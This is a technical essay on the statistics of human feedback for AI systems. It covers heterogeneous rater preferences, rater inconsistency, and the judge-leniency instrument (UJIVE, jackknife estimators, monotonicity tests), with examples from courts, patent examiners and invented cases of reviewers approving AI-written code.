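If one system has to serve everyone, some standard has to prevail. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, argue for maximizing the average reward across types of user, with each person counting equally, and consider unequal weights hard to justify. They also show that ordinary training on anonymous comparisons doesn't maximize this average.

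In one of their examples, three equally common types of user want summaries of different lengths:

| Type of user | Reward for short | Reward for medium | Reward for long |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Short and long summaries have the highest average reward, but the medium summary wins 50.3% of pooled comparisons against each of them. This happens because types A and C each mildly prefer it to one or both alternatives, and a comparison records little of how strongly people feel. Direct preference optimization would therefore favor the medium summary, even though no type strongly wants it. Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can recover the average reward from anonymous comparisons alone, but a partial correction is possible if we know which pairs of comparisons came from the same person.

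### Differences that come from the question

Keeping a difference between raters makes sense only if it reflects something they believe. *Annotation Sensitivity* randomly assigned raters to five versions of a form for labeling hate speech and offensive language, and the form's design affected the models trained on the labels. Because the assignment was random, differences in the raters' values are unlikely to explain that effect.

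In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue that some ratings express no preference. One PRISM participant rated the same polite reply to "Hello" on three occasions, with scores of 10, 50 and 100. One PluriHarms rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded request for much the same thing. Across three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. The PRISM example may be weaker evidence than it looks, because participants often saw several answers together and this one may have scored the reply against different alternatives.

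Their main result is that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of the prompts in PluriHarms. They measured inconsistency from the spread of each rater's scores, rather than by asking people the same question twice. They grouped the prompts into themes, such as self-harm and privacy, and divided the variance of a rater's scores within a theme by the variance in random sets of that rater's scores. They treated a high ratio as inconsistent. But Li and colleagues designed the prompts to range from harmless to dangerous. A rater who gives 10 to a question about preventing self-harm and 90 to a request for methods may be judging consistently, even though their scores vary widely within one theme.

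The more consistent half of the raters rated harm 13 points higher on average than the other half, and the correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65. Filtering out inconsistent raters therefore makes the labels stricter. A developer who treated this as routine quality control would be changing the standard for harm without saying so.

The 18.6% figure also appears too high for what it describes. Ghafouri and colleagues simulated five-rater panels that decided each prompt by majority vote. Compared with panels drawn from all raters, panels from the consistent half changed 17 of 150 verdicts (11.3%), and panels from the inconsistent half changed 11 (7.3%). The 18.6% seems to be the sum of the two, but removing the inconsistent raters would change only the 17. A randomly chosen half might also change some verdicts, and the researchers report no such comparison. They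 leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

Having raters judge the same items again would be a better test. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, preferably in a later session, and rewording some items for important datasets. If a rater is equally strict each time, the strictness is probably not a chance result of how the question was asked. It may still reflect an unintended reading of the instructions, because a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "emotionally supportive" will also be consistent when retested.

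### Whose standard counts

Even a stable difference between raters may not deserve to be kept. *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021) found that raters who saw a social group as less competent were less likely to label posts mentioning that group as hate speech. Their leniency may be consistent and still reflect prejudice. Sachdeva and colleagues defend the stricter judgments of targeted groups but reject judgments that reinforce white supremacy, a moral distinction that cannot be derived from a rater model.

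The right standard depends on what the system is for. A forum for a targeted minority has good reason to use its members' threshold for hateful comments. A company that must enforce a legal definition needs raters who apply that definition even if they disagree with it. For a general-purpose assistant, the standard might be the average of its users' thresholds, or something stricter if allowing a dangerous answer is much worse than refusing a harmless one.

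A developer can use statistics to measure how much the choice of standard matters. In the filter example, the filter blocks the comment under the targeted group's standard but allows it under the other raters' standard. The developer can calculate how many comments would be blocked under the first standard but not the second, and publish that number along with the standard it chose.

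## Using strictness as a natural experiment

A developer who is deciding how strict to be needs to know what a looser standard would let through. The outputs that have already passed are a poor guide, because they are probably better than the ones a looser standard would add. But if raters differ in strictness, some of them already apply a looser standard. If outputs are assigned to raters at random, the developer can compare what happened to the outputs that lenient raters reviewed with what happened to those that strict raters reviewed. Economists developed this method, called the leniency instrument, to study courts and patent offices.

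### How the instrument works for patents

Suppose we want to know whether getting a patent makes a startup more inventive, measured by how many patent applications it files over the next five years. We can't find out just by comparing startups that got a patent with startups that didn't, because startups with better scientists win more patents and would have invented more afterwards even without them.

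Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues start from the simplest way around this, in which a coin flip sends each application to a soft examiner or a tough one. The numbers below are invented:

| Kind of startup | Share of startups | Soft examiner | Tough examiner | Later applications without a patent | Later applications with a patent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 50% | grants | grants | 4 | 5 |
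| Middling | 20% | grants | refuses | 2 | 3 |
| Weak | 30% | refuses | refuses | 1 | 2 |

A patent leads every startup to file exactly one more application later. But startups with a patent file 4.7 later applications on average and those without one file 1.25, so comparing the two averages gives an estimated effect of 3.4.

Comparing the two examiners gives the right answer. The soft examiner's startups file 3.4 later applications on average, and the tough examiner's file 3.2. The coin flip gave both examiners the same mix of startups, so the gap of 0.2 must come from the middling ones, whose patents depended on the flip. They make up only 20% of the total, so the effect on each of them is 0.2 / 0.2 = 1. In general,

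effect of approval = difference in average outcome / difference in approval rate

The analyst doesn't need to know which startups are middling. The examiner's leniency is the instrument, meaning something that shifts a decision but has no other connection to the outcome. With more than two examiners, the formula becomes the covariance of leniency with the outcome divided by the covariance of leniency with the decision.

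### Approving or blocking AI outputs

Suppose an AI system writes changes to a company's software. A platform sends each change at random to one of two raters, who approves or blocks it. Some approved changes later turn out to be faulty.

| | Strict rater | Lenient rater | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes reviewed | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Approved | 60 | 80 | 20 |
| Approved and faulty | 3 | 8 | 5 |
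| Fault rate | 5% | 10% | 25% |

If the lenient rater approves everything the strict one would, the extra 20 approvals are the marginal changes. They contain the extra 5 faults, a rate of 25%. This is much higher than either rater's overall fault rate. The lenient rater's overall rate is lower because it also includes the 60 approvals that both raters would have given.

A developer choosing between the two standards needs the marginal rate. Approving the marginal changes adds 15 sound ones and 5 faulty ones, so it is worthwhile only if the harm from a faulty change is less than three times the benefit of a sound one. A developer who relied on the lenient rater's overall rate of 10% would have set that limit at nine times.

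A hundred changes per rater are far too few for a precise estimate. The 25% estimate has a standard error of about 17 percentage points, because the calculation divides a noisy difference in faults by a fairly small difference in approvals. With 10,000 changes per rater, the standard error would be 1.7 points.

The estimate also describes only the marginal changes. It doesn't tell us how many faults there are among the changes that both raters block.

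### Faults that appear only after approval

The developer may also want to know how often the AI system's changes would be faulty if nobody reviewed them. This is hard to estimate because nobody sees whether a blocked change would have failed. The approved changes are a selected group, and even the lenient rater blocked 20 out of 100.

One answer is to extend a straight line. Going from 60 approvals to 80 added 5 faults, so going from 80 to 100 would add another 5, for a total of 13 faults per 100 changes. This assumes that the last 20 changes are faulty as often as the previous 20. If looser standards let in worse changes, the last 20 are worse and 13 is a lower bound. The upper bound is 28, reached if every change the lenient rater blocked was faulty.

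Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, faced the same problem in New York City. A defendant detained before trial can't miss a court date or commit a new crime, so the data don't show whether that person would have done either if released. They imagined a "supremely lenient" judge who releases nearly everybody. If that judge's cases were assigned at random, the misconduct rate among the released defendants would be close to the rate for all defendants. No such judge existed, so they plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the defendants that judge released, and extended the pattern to a release rate of 100%.

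They extrapolated the rate among released people, whereas the calculation above extrapolated the number of faults. In the software example, the fault rate among approved changes rises from 5% at 60 approvals to 10% at 80, so a straight line reaches 15% at 100. Their method therefore implies 7 faults among the last 20 changes, where the first method assumed 5. With only two raters, we can't tell which line is right.

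Arnold and colleagues had 268 judges and 595,186 cases, and several of the judges released more than 90% of defendants, so they didn't have to extrapolate far to estimate the misconduct rate if everyone were released. Their estimates still varied somewhat with the shape of the line, from 39.4% to 43.6% for Black defendants and from 31.9% to 34.6% for white defendants. They used these rates to compare how often judges released Black and white defendants of equal risk. They attributed 4.2 points of the 6.8-point gap in release rates to the judges' decisions, and the rest to differences in risk.

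They also tested the extrapolation on a quantity they could check. They predicted each defendant's misconduct from traits such as criminal record, which they knew for detained people too, and then used only released defendants to estimate the average prediction for all defendants. The estimates were close to the true averages, though the confidence interval for white defendants narrowly excluded the true average.

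This method doesn't require judges to agree on who is the greater risk. In a simple model where judges differ in both skill and leniency, fitting a straight line gives the right answer as long as skill is unrelated to leniency. If the most lenient judges were also the least skilled, the pattern would curve and a straight line would give the wrong answer.

A software developer may be able to avoid the extrapolation by running a random sample of changes in a test environment, regardless of how raters judged them. This serves the same purpose as the supremely lenient judge. With 2,000 changes, the standard error would be about 0.8 percentage points, small enough to distinguish 13% from 15% most of the time. This only works for faults that show up in testing.

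### Four conditions and how AI review could break them

The calculation for marginal items depends on four conditions. Chyn and colleagues describe how courts can violate them, and most of those problems have close parallels in AI review.

First, work has to be assigned to raters at random, at least within known groups. Judges break this condition when they specialize in certain kinds of cases. A software team would break it by sending risky changes to its most careful rater. If that rater is also the strictest, the risky changes will produce extra faults among the strict rater's changes, and the marginal changes will look safer than they are. Letting raters pick their own work from a queue also breaks the condition, because some will choose the short and easy changes.

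The second condition, which economists call the exclusion restriction, is that a rater affects the outcome only by approving or blocking. Chyn and colleagues give the example of judges who decide both whether to grant bail and whether to appoint a lawyer, since the lawyer may affect the verdict as much as time in jail does. For AI outputs, a rater who also edits would be an obvious violation. Suppose the strict rater in the example quietly repaired three faulty changes before approving them. Without the repairs, that rater's approvals would have contained 6 faults, so the marginal changes contain only 2 and their true fault rate is 10%. The developer would estimate 25%, because they would attribute the effect of the repairs to the difference in standards.

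Keeping the unedited outputs lets the developer check whether strict raters edit more. The developer can also treat editing as a second decision with its own effect, and use differences between raters to estimate the effects of both decisions at once. Chyn and colleagues warn that this usually requires each decision to have the same effect on every item, or strong assumptions about how raters choose between the decisions.

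Third, raters have to differ enough in strictness. When a formula dictates a court's decisions, no judge is more lenient than another. Similarly, an AI developer will have little variation to use if its raters follow a detailed checklist or an automatic test instead of their own judgment. If fault rates are like those in the example and the standard deviation between raters is 6 points, as in the earlier approval example, a standard error of 5 points would take at least 6,300 outputs. Halving the differences between raters would quadruple that number. Training raters to apply one standard therefore makes grades more consistent but removes the variation that the natural experiment needs.

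The last condition is monotonicity, which means that the lenient rater would approve everything the strict one approves. In other words, all raters rank the items in the same order and differ only in their threshold for approval. This would fail if the strict rater cares mainly about security and the lenient one mainly about readability. Suppose the lenient rater approves 30 changes that the strict one would block, but blocks 10 that the strict one would approve. The difference in approvals is still 20. If the 10 contain no faults, all 5 extra faults are among the 30, a rate of 17%, but the formula divides 5 by 20 and still gives 25%.

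The conditions also determine whose effect the method measures when there are many raters. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues show that the estimate is an average over all pairs of raters, weighted by the square of each pair's difference in leniency. If raters do equal amounts of work, a pair 20 points apart counts four times as much as a pair 10 points apart. They also show that the average can remain meaningful under a weaker form of monotonicity. This form lets raters disagree about individual items, as long as the raters who would approve an item are more lenient on average than those who would block it.

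### Why an item's own label causes bias

Nobody knows a rater's true leniency, so the analyst has to estimate it. The traditional method, two-stage least squares, calculates each rater's approval rate from the data and uses those rates as the instrument. This works well when a few raters each review many items, but when many raters each review only a few, it partly brings back the bias it was meant to remove.

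Raters with the same standard still differ in their approval rates because some happen to receive better outputs. Two-stage least squares treats these lucky raters as lenient, so it attributes their outputs' good outcomes to approval, even though the outputs were good to begin with. In the extreme case of one output per rater, a rater's approval rate is just the decision on that output, and the method gives the same answer as an ordinary regression of the outcome on approval.

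Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues give a rule of thumb for the size of the problem:

bias of two-stage least squares ≈ bias of ordinary regression / expected F statistic

The F statistic measures how much raters' approval rates vary relative to what luck alone would produce, so a value of 1 means no detectable difference between raters. (The full rule also multiplies the F statistic by a factor that is usually close to 1.) In the earlier example, where each rater judged 100 items, the variance of approval rates was 0.0064, and luck alone would produce 0.0024. The F statistic is therefore about 0.0064 / 0.0024 = 2.7, and two-stage least squares keeps about 1/2.7, or 37%, of the ordinary bias.

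In the software company example, the marginal changes have a fault rate of 25%, but an ordinary regression gives the rate among all approved changes, which is about 8%. With an F statistic of 2.7, two-stage least squares would give an estimate of about 19%, which would make a looser standard look safer than it is.

Having each rater review more items would reduce this bias, because chance would then have less effect on each rater's measured strictness. With 1,000 items each, the F statistic would be about 18 and the remaining bias about 6% of the original. Hiring more raters who each review 100 items doesn't reduce the bias.

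### Leaving out the item's own label

A better remedy is to estimate a rater's leniency for each output from the other outputs that rater judged. If a rater approved 6 of 10 outputs, the analyst uses 5/9 for each approved output and 6/9 for each blocked one. This keeps an output's own quality from affecting the leniency measure assigned to it. The method is called the jackknife, and more than 90% of the studies that Chyn and colleagues surveyed used some version of it.

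The ordinary jackknife can become biased when the analyst has to compare raters within many queues or weeks. It calculates the leave-out rates and then subtracts their queue average, which includes the output's own label. In the example, the ten leave-out rates add up to 6 × 5/9 + 4 × 6/9 = 6, the number of outputs the rater approved. The average leave-out rate in a queue is therefore the queue's approval rate, with every label included. In a queue of 20 outputs, approving one raises that average by 5 percentage points, which makes its rater look 5 points stricter relative to the queue and brings back the bias, usually in the opposite direction.

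The jackknife's own bias is negligible when there are few controls, but with many controls it can grow as large as the two-stage least squares bias it was supposed to remove. According to a formula from Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, with 200 rater indicators and an expected F statistic of 2.7, the jackknife's bias is about 2% of the two-stage least squares bias if there are 2 controls and about 110% if there are 100.

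They recommend the unbiased jackknife instrumental variables estimator, or UJIVE, which changes the order of the steps:

1. Adjust the indicators for who rated what, so that they compare each rater with others in the same queue. This uses only the assignments, not the raters' decisions.
2. For each item, estimate the differences between raters from all the other items.
3. Combine the two to get the relative leniency of that item's rater, and use it as the instrument.

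No step uses the item's own label. A matrix shortcut does all the calculations at once, so the analyst doesn't have to run a separate regression for each item. Chyn and colleagues also suggest UJIVE as the default. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues advise against building a leniency measure by hand and feeding it into a standard program, because small differences in how the measure handles the controls can cause large biases, and the program will treat the estimated leniency as if it were known exactly.

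Many researchers reject an instrument if its F statistic is below 10, because two-stage least squares would then keep more than a tenth of the bias of ordinary least squares. This cutoff is unnecessary with UJIVE, which can be nearly unbiased even with a small F statistic if there are enough raters. Chyn and colleagues found that screening on the F statistic is also unnecessary with a jackknife, using simulations of 100 judges who each had 100 cases. The jackknife's confidence intervals didn't miss the true effect more often than they should, however little the judges differed. Those from two-stage least squares missed it far too often when the judges were similar.

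### When to cluster the standard errors

Clustering standard errors means treating groups of items, rather than single items, as the independent pieces of evidence. As with balance tests, the right unit is the one the platform assigned. Standard errors should therefore be clustered by batch if the platform assigned batches, but they don't need clustering if it assigned outputs one by one.

When items come in batches, the jackknife has to leave out an item's whole batch, because the labels on the other items in the batch partly reveal that item's quality. Each rater therefore needs several batches, or no labels will be left to estimate that rater's leniency.

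Many studies cluster standard errors by judge, often to be cautious. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues argue that random assignment never justifies this, and that unnecessary clustering can make standard errors too large. They acknowledge that nobody has formally extended this argument to settings with many examiners, but consider it natural to apply it there.

### What the patent data show

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues tried these methods on data from a 2020 study by Farre-Mensa, Hegde and Ljungqvist on what a first patent is worth to a startup. The data cover 32,514 first-time applications, 65% of which succeeded. Many units of the patent office assign applications to examiners by the last digit of the serial number, and others give each new application to the first available examiner. The analysis compares examiners within the same unit and year.

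The table shows by how many percentage points a first patent raised the chance of each later event, with standard errors in brackets:

| Later event | UJIVE | Two-stage least squares, examiner indicators | Two-stage least squares, original study's leniency measure | Ordinary regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files another application | 17.3 (5.5) | 23.2 (1.6) | 26.5 (2.3) | 23.4 (0.6) |
| Gets another application approved | 25.9 (5.0) | 24.0 (1.4) | 25.0 (2.0) | 22.3 (0.5) |
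| Has a later patent cited | 18.3 (4.9) | 17.3 (1.4) | 21.0 (2.0) | 16.4 (0.5) |

All four methods estimate that a patent helps. For filing again, two-stage least squares gives almost the same answer as ordinary regression, as the theory predicts when there are many examiners. Its standard error is less than a third of UJIVE's, which overstates its precision. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues write that two-stage least squares with examiner indicators falls between UJIVE and ordinary regression, which is true for five of the six outcomes they report. The exception is the number of later applications, measured on a logarithmic scale, where its estimate is 0.374, compared with 0.323 for UJIVE and 0.357 for ordinary regression.

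The data don't prove that ordinary regression was wrong here. Its estimate for filing again differs from UJIVE's by 6.1 points, only slightly more than UJIVE's standard error, so chance could explain the gap. The case for UJIVE rests more on theory than on these results.

The checks on random assignment are reassuring but incomplete. Seven of eight traits, including earlier venture funding, showed no significant link with examiner leniency. The European and Japanese patent offices' decisions on the same inventions would have been the most useful traits, because they measure quality independently. But only 3,287 applications had a European decision and 1,206 a Japanese one, too few to detect even a fairly large imbalance.

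The marginal applications resembled the rest in most respects. Among applications with a European decision, about 20% of the marginal ones had succeeded, compared with 37% overall. We would expect a lower rate for borderline cases, but the difference is not statistically significant.

Examiners also differ in speed, which is a concern because a quick answer may help a startup whether or not it gets the patent. The analyst can use UJIVE to test whether an examiner's leniency predicts how long the review took.

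### How close anyone has come with AI

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have used the leniency instrument on people who grade or approve AI outputs. Applying it to AI feedback is a proposal, and the software example above is invented.

The closest work concerns judges who can overrule an algorithm. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 bail cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. Software scored each defendant's risk and recommended release or detention. The judges overruled 12% of its release recommendations and 54% of its detention recommendations.

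Angelova and colleagues tested whether the judges' overrides made decisions more accurate. A strict judge will have less misconduct among released defendants just by releasing fewer people, so they compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. The algorithm would have released some people whom the judges detained, so the researchers had to estimate how those people would have behaved if released. They did this by extrapolating across randomly assigned judges, as in the New York study, rather than with the leniency instrument.

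About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done alone, which raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average. The other 10% did better. A company could use the same approach to find out which of its raters do better than an automatic filter, provided it assigned the work at random and could observe faults in what they approved.

The study gives another example of strictness changing over time. After hearing the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, the less accurate judges became much more likely to detain other people, including those with low risk scores. A rater who has just approved an AI output that caused an expensive failure might react similarly. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions* (2025) points out that most research in this area assumes that a judge's tendency to follow an algorithm doesn't change.

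Code review looks promising for trying the instrument on AI outputs, because software teams already record who approved each change and often trace later faults back to specific changes. However, teams tend to choose reviewers who know the code rather than assigning them at random. Research on how people review AI-written code still relies partly on surveys. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked reviewers how willing they would be to review the same types of change from people and from AI systems. The questions about human work always came first, and the study does not claim to measure the causal effect of AI authorship.

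Unlike most courts, a developer can pay for a second review that doesn't affect the decision. The lenient rater decides whether an output is released, and the strict rater's verdict is only recorded. The developer can then see which approved outputs the strict rater would have blocked and count their faults directly. This doubles the cost of reviewing, but it doesn't depend on monotonicity, and a few hundred of these outputs would give a more precise fault rate than thousands of outputs reviewed once.

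## Whether raters differ only in strictness

The natural experiment depends on monotonicity, the assumption that a lenient rater would approve every output a stricter rater approves. Subtracting a rater's offset assumes that the rater is equally harsh on every output. Both methods require raters to agree about which outputs are better and to differ only in strictness.

### One ranking with different cutoffs

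Monotonicity is a stronger condition than it may seem, even though it concerns only raters' decisions and not their reasons. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues explain, citing a 2002 result by the economist Edward Vytlacil, that it is equivalent to assuming that all raters rank the items in the same order and that each approves every item above a personal cutoff.

If two raters share a ranking, the one with the lower cutoff approves everything the other does. Conversely, suppose monotonicity holds for three raters who approve 50%, 70% and 90% of the items. We can then build a ranking from their decisions alone. The items that all three approve go at the top, followed by those that only the two more lenient raters approve, those that only the most lenient approves, and those that nobody approves. Each rater's decisions match a cutoff on this ranking, even if no rater had it in mind. A single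 item that the 50% rater approves and the 70% rater blocks would make such a ranking impossible.

Raters may rank items differently because they care about different things. Patent examiners judge usefulness, novelty and non-obviousness, and probably don't all weigh them the same way. BI Norwegian Business School's *Are strict judges always strict?* (2026) gives the example of a judge who is tough on drug offenses but lenient toward white-collar crime. Raters who want the same thing may also differ in how well they recognize it.

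### Two reviewers with the same approval rate

Suppose 20 of every 100 software changes written by an AI system are faulty. A reviewer forms an impression of how risky each change looks and blocks it if the impression is above a cutoff. The impressions are noisy, averaging 0 for sound changes and d′ (pronounced "d-prime") for faulty ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The reviewer's skill is measured by d′. At 0 the reviewer can't tell faulty changes from sound ones, and at 3 the two kinds rarely look alike.

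The table shows two reviewers who differ in both skill and cutoff:

| Per 100 changes | Skilled reviewer (d′ = 2.3, cutoff 1.04) | Less skilled reviewer (d′ = 0.84, cutoff 0.71) |
|---|---|---|
| Sound and approved | 68 | 61 |
| Faulty and approved | 2 | 9 |
| Sound and blocked | 12 | 19 |
| Faulty and blocked | 18 | 11 |

Both reviewers approve 70% of changes, so they look equally strict. If they also ranked changes the same way, they would approve the same ones and let through the same number of faults. But the skilled reviewer lets through 2 faults and the less skilled one lets through 9, so their rankings must differ, as long as the platform assigns changes at random and neither reviewer affects the outcome in another way, such as by repairing code. Out of every 100 changes, there are at least 7 that only the less skilled reviewer would approve and at least 7 that only the skilled reviewer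 would approve.

A developer needs enough data to rule out luck. With 100 changes per reviewer, the seven-point gap has a standard error of 3.2 points, so it is barely significant. With 1,000 each, the standard error falls to 1 point.

These counts don't prove a difference in skill. A reviewer who cares little about faults and blocks untidy code could produce the same numbers. Asking both reviewers to judge some changes again may help distinguish the two explanations, because a reviewer with noisy impressions will often change their verdict, while one with different priorities should be more consistent.

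Experts in other fields differ in skill by about as much as these two reviewers. *Observable Classification Patterns and Diagnostic Uncertainty in Parotid Ultrasound* estimated d′ values from 0.83 to 2.52 for six examiners who looked for cancer in images of a salivary gland. The two least skilled examiners were the most inclined to call a growth malignant. *Judicial Errors* (Norris, 2017) used second-round rulings in Canadian refugee appeals to check first-round ones. Judges who approved the same share of claimants disagreed about the right decision for 13% of them, close to the minimum of 14% in the software example.

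Skill can also affect how strict a rater appears. A radiologist who can't easily tell healthy lungs from sick ones, and who is afraid of missing an illness, has to diagnose illness in many healthy people. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Chan, Gentzkow and Yu in which skill accounted for about 40% of the variation in radiologists' leniency.

### When skill and leniency go together

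Differences in skill do the most damage to the natural experiment when they are related to leniency. Suppose each of the two reviewers could apply either a strict cutoff that approves 60 changes or a looser one that approves 80. The noisy-impression model gives these results:

| Reviewers compared | Faults among 60 approvals | Faults among 80 approvals | Faults per extra approval |
|---|---|---|---|
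| Skilled reviewer at both cutoffs | 0.9 | 4.6 | 18% |
| Less skilled reviewer at both cutoffs | 6.8 | 11.7 | 25% |
| Skilled reviewer strict, less skilled one lenient | 0.9 | 11.7 | 54% |
| Less skilled reviewer strict, skilled one lenient | 6.8 | 4.6 | −11% |

The first two rows show the effect of asking either reviewer to be more lenient. The last two show the effect the leniency instrument would estimate by comparing the two reviewers. If the lenient reviewer is the less skilled one, a looser standard looks two to three times as risky as it is, but if the lenient reviewer is the more skilled one, it appears to prevent faults.

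With equal numbers of the four kinds of reviewer, the instrument gives 21%, midway between the correct figures for the two skill levels. Chan and colleagues therefore assume that skill is unrelated to leniency, along with a second condition about reviewers of equal skill. According to Chyn and colleagues, the radiology data violated these assumptions, which made the instrument's estimates misleading.

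### Tests that need only one rating per item

Frandsen, Lefgren and Leslie (2023), in *Judging Judge Fixed Effects*, propose a test based on each rater's approval rate and average outcome. If raters differ only in strictness, those with the same approval rate should have the same average outcome, apart from chance. When approval rates differ, the outcomes can't differ by more than the extra approvals could have caused. If the less skilled reviewer became slightly more lenient and approved 72 changes, about 9.5 would be faulty. The skilled reviewer approved 70, of which 2 were faulty. Under a shared ranking, 2 extra approvals couldn't add about 7.5 faults.

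Chyn and colleagues ran the test on the Miami bail data and rejected the assumptions at the 1% level. Among judges with similar release rates, defendants' conviction rates differed by more than chance would explain. The test can't show whether the judges ranked defendants differently or affected convictions in some other way.

Average outcomes also leave out some of the evidence. *A Sharp Test for the Judge Leniency Design* (Coulibaly, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) examines approved and blocked cases separately, and each range of outcomes within them. For software changes, the test requires that neither the number of faulty approvals nor the number of sound approvals falls as raters become more lenient. The last row of the table fails because faulty approvals fall from 6.8 to 4.6. That row could pass the earlier test, which by default allows an approval to raise or lower the number of faults.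 On court data from a 2018 study by Stevenson, the new test rejected the assumptions for robbery, drug selling and drug possession.

A "sharp" test uses all the relevant information in the outcomes, decisions and approval rates. If the data pass, some group of raters with a shared ranking could have produced them, though the actual raters may not share one. The pair of reviewers with the misleading estimate of 54% would pass, because the lenient reviewer approves more of both the faulty and the sound changes. Yet if the two reviewers' noise is independent, they don't share a ranking, since the strict one approves about 9 of every 100 changes that the lenient one blocks.

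### A weaker condition that may be enough

Raters probably never share a ranking exactly, but the instrument can still work under the weaker condition mentioned earlier, which Frandsen and colleagues call average monotonicity. It requires only that, for each item, the raters who would approve it are at least as lenient, on average, as those who would block it.

Suppose five raters do equal amounts of work and approve 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of items. The instrument gives each item a weight proportional to

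sum over the raters who would approve it of (rater's approval rate − average approval rate)

If the 60%, 80% and 90% raters would approve an item, the sum is −10 + 10 + 20 = 20. The weight is positive, even though the 60% rater approves an item that the 70% rater blocks. If only the 50% and 60% raters would approve it, the sum is −20 − 10 = −30. When an item's weight is negative, a fault caused by approving it lowers the estimated fault rate. With only two raters, no one else can offset a reversal, so average monotonicity is the same as ordinary monotonicity.

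Negative weights on some items distort the estimate only to the extent that approving those items has a different effect from approving the others.

A developer can partly check average monotonicity by testing whether raters who are lenient overall also approve more items of each kind, such as code or medical answers. The Miami judges passed this kind of check in every group of defendants that Chyn and colleagues tried. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest using UJIVE to estimate what share of the marginal items has some trait, such as being written in Python. An estimate below 0% or above 100% by more than chance allows indicates a problem, though they expect this test to detect only gross violations.

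### Judges who decide the same case

Courts where several judges vote on the same case provide more direct evidence. Sigstad (2026), in *Monotonicity among Judges*, compared judges' votes on identical cases with how strict each judge was overall:

| | São Paulo Appeal Court | Brazilian Superior Court | US Supreme Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges per panel | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| Cases | 1,306 | 76 | 1,516 |
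| Ordinary monotonicity violated | 35% | 49% | 42% |
| Average monotonicity violated | 11% | 9% | 4% |
| Total of the negative weights | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

BI Norwegian Business School describes the violation rates as shares of the cases where judges disagreed. A case violates ordinary monotonicity if the more lenient judge in even one pair votes more harshly than the stricter one, and a panel of five has ten pairs in which this can happen. It happened less often in any individual pair. In a typical pair of São Paulo judges with neighboring levels of strictness, the stricter judge was harsher in 14% of their shared cases and the more lenient judge in 3%.

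The bias equals the total negative weight times the difference in effects between cases with negative weights and the rest. If the effect is 0.6 for cases with negative weights and 0.3 for the rest, the estimate is off by about 0.09 × 0.3 = 0.03 in São Paulo and 0.003 in the US Supreme Court. This supports the view that the instrument usually works well enough in courts, even though judges clearly don't all rank cases in the same order.

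Sigstad also tested whether the usual checks would have found these violations if each vote had come from a separate case. Judges who were strict about drug crimes were also strict about property, violent and economic crimes, as monotonicity requires. The test from Frandsen and colleagues rejected when Sigstad pooled all the panels, but pooling adds an assumption that fails in these courts. The test did not reject in any single panel, even when Sigstad chose simulated outcomes that made the violations as harmful as possible. Passing such tests is therefore only weak evidence of a shared ranking.

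Panels may hide some disagreements because judges influence one another. The first votes in São Paulo imply that two judges should disagree in at least 7% of cases, but pairs on the same panel disagreed in only 0.6%. Having a colleague who was 10 points stricter made a judge 3.5 points more likely to vote for the prosecution. Sigstad's violation rates apply to judges who decide alone only if panels reduce reversals and ordinary disagreements by the same proportion.

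The bias may not be as small in human feedback on AI. When two raters have almost the same approval rate, nearly half of their disagreements are reversals, whatever the cause. Companies that train raters to a common standard bring their approval rates closer together. Crowd workers may also differ more in skill than appeal judges.

### Counting reversals in AI feedback

Developers can often check directly whether raters differ only in strictness, because several people rate the same AI output, usually without seeing each other's answers. In PluriHarms, for example, every rater graded every prompt. When raters approve or reject items, a developer can compare two raters by counting the items that only the one who is stricter overall approved. With numerical scores, the developer can set a pass mark and do the same count, or count the pairs of items that the two raters put in opposite orders.

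The raw count of reversals is too high because raters are not fully consistent. Suppose a strict rater would approve 60 of 100 items and a lenient rater would approve the same 60 and 20 more, but each gives the wrong verdict 10% of the time by accident. On average, they agree on 69.2 items, only the lenient rater approves 23.4, and only the strict rater approves 7.4. Those 7.4 items look like reversals and make up about 24% of the disagreements, even though both raters rank the items the same way.

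Repeated items show how large this problem is. A rater who slips with probability e will give two different verdicts on the same item with probability 2e(1 − e), which is 18% here. This is a realistic figure, since the two people who labeled research papers in the earlier study changed 16% and 24% of their labels on repeated items. If both raters slip equally often and at random, the developer can estimate e from the repeats and correct the count:

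true reversals = [(1 − e)² × reversals − e(1 − e) × agreements + e² × other disagreements] / (1 − 2e)²

In the example, this gives (5.99 − 6.23 + 0.23) / 0.64, which is zero apart from rounding error. If the developer had instead counted 12 reversals, 64 agreements and 24 other disagreements, the formula would give about 6.6 real reversals.

The formula assumes that slips are equally common on all items, but they are probably more common on borderline ones. A simpler check that avoids this assumption is to have both raters grade the apparent reversals again, mixed with other items so that they don't stand out. If the lenient rater is at least as likely as the strict one to approve each item, the lenient rater should approve at least as many of the repeats. In the example, the strict rater would approve 68% of them the second time and the lenient one 71%. If the strict rater still approves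 clearly more, some of the reversals are real. The check fails if raters remember their first answers.

Establishing which rater is more lenient also requires enough items. Sigstad explains that if the judges are ordered wrongly, counting reversals with the same votes used to order them makes the count slightly too low, while using separate votes makes it too high. In São Paulo, leaving each case out when ordering the judges raised the violation rate only from 35% to 36%, but two raters of AI output with 20 shared items could easily end up in the wrong order.

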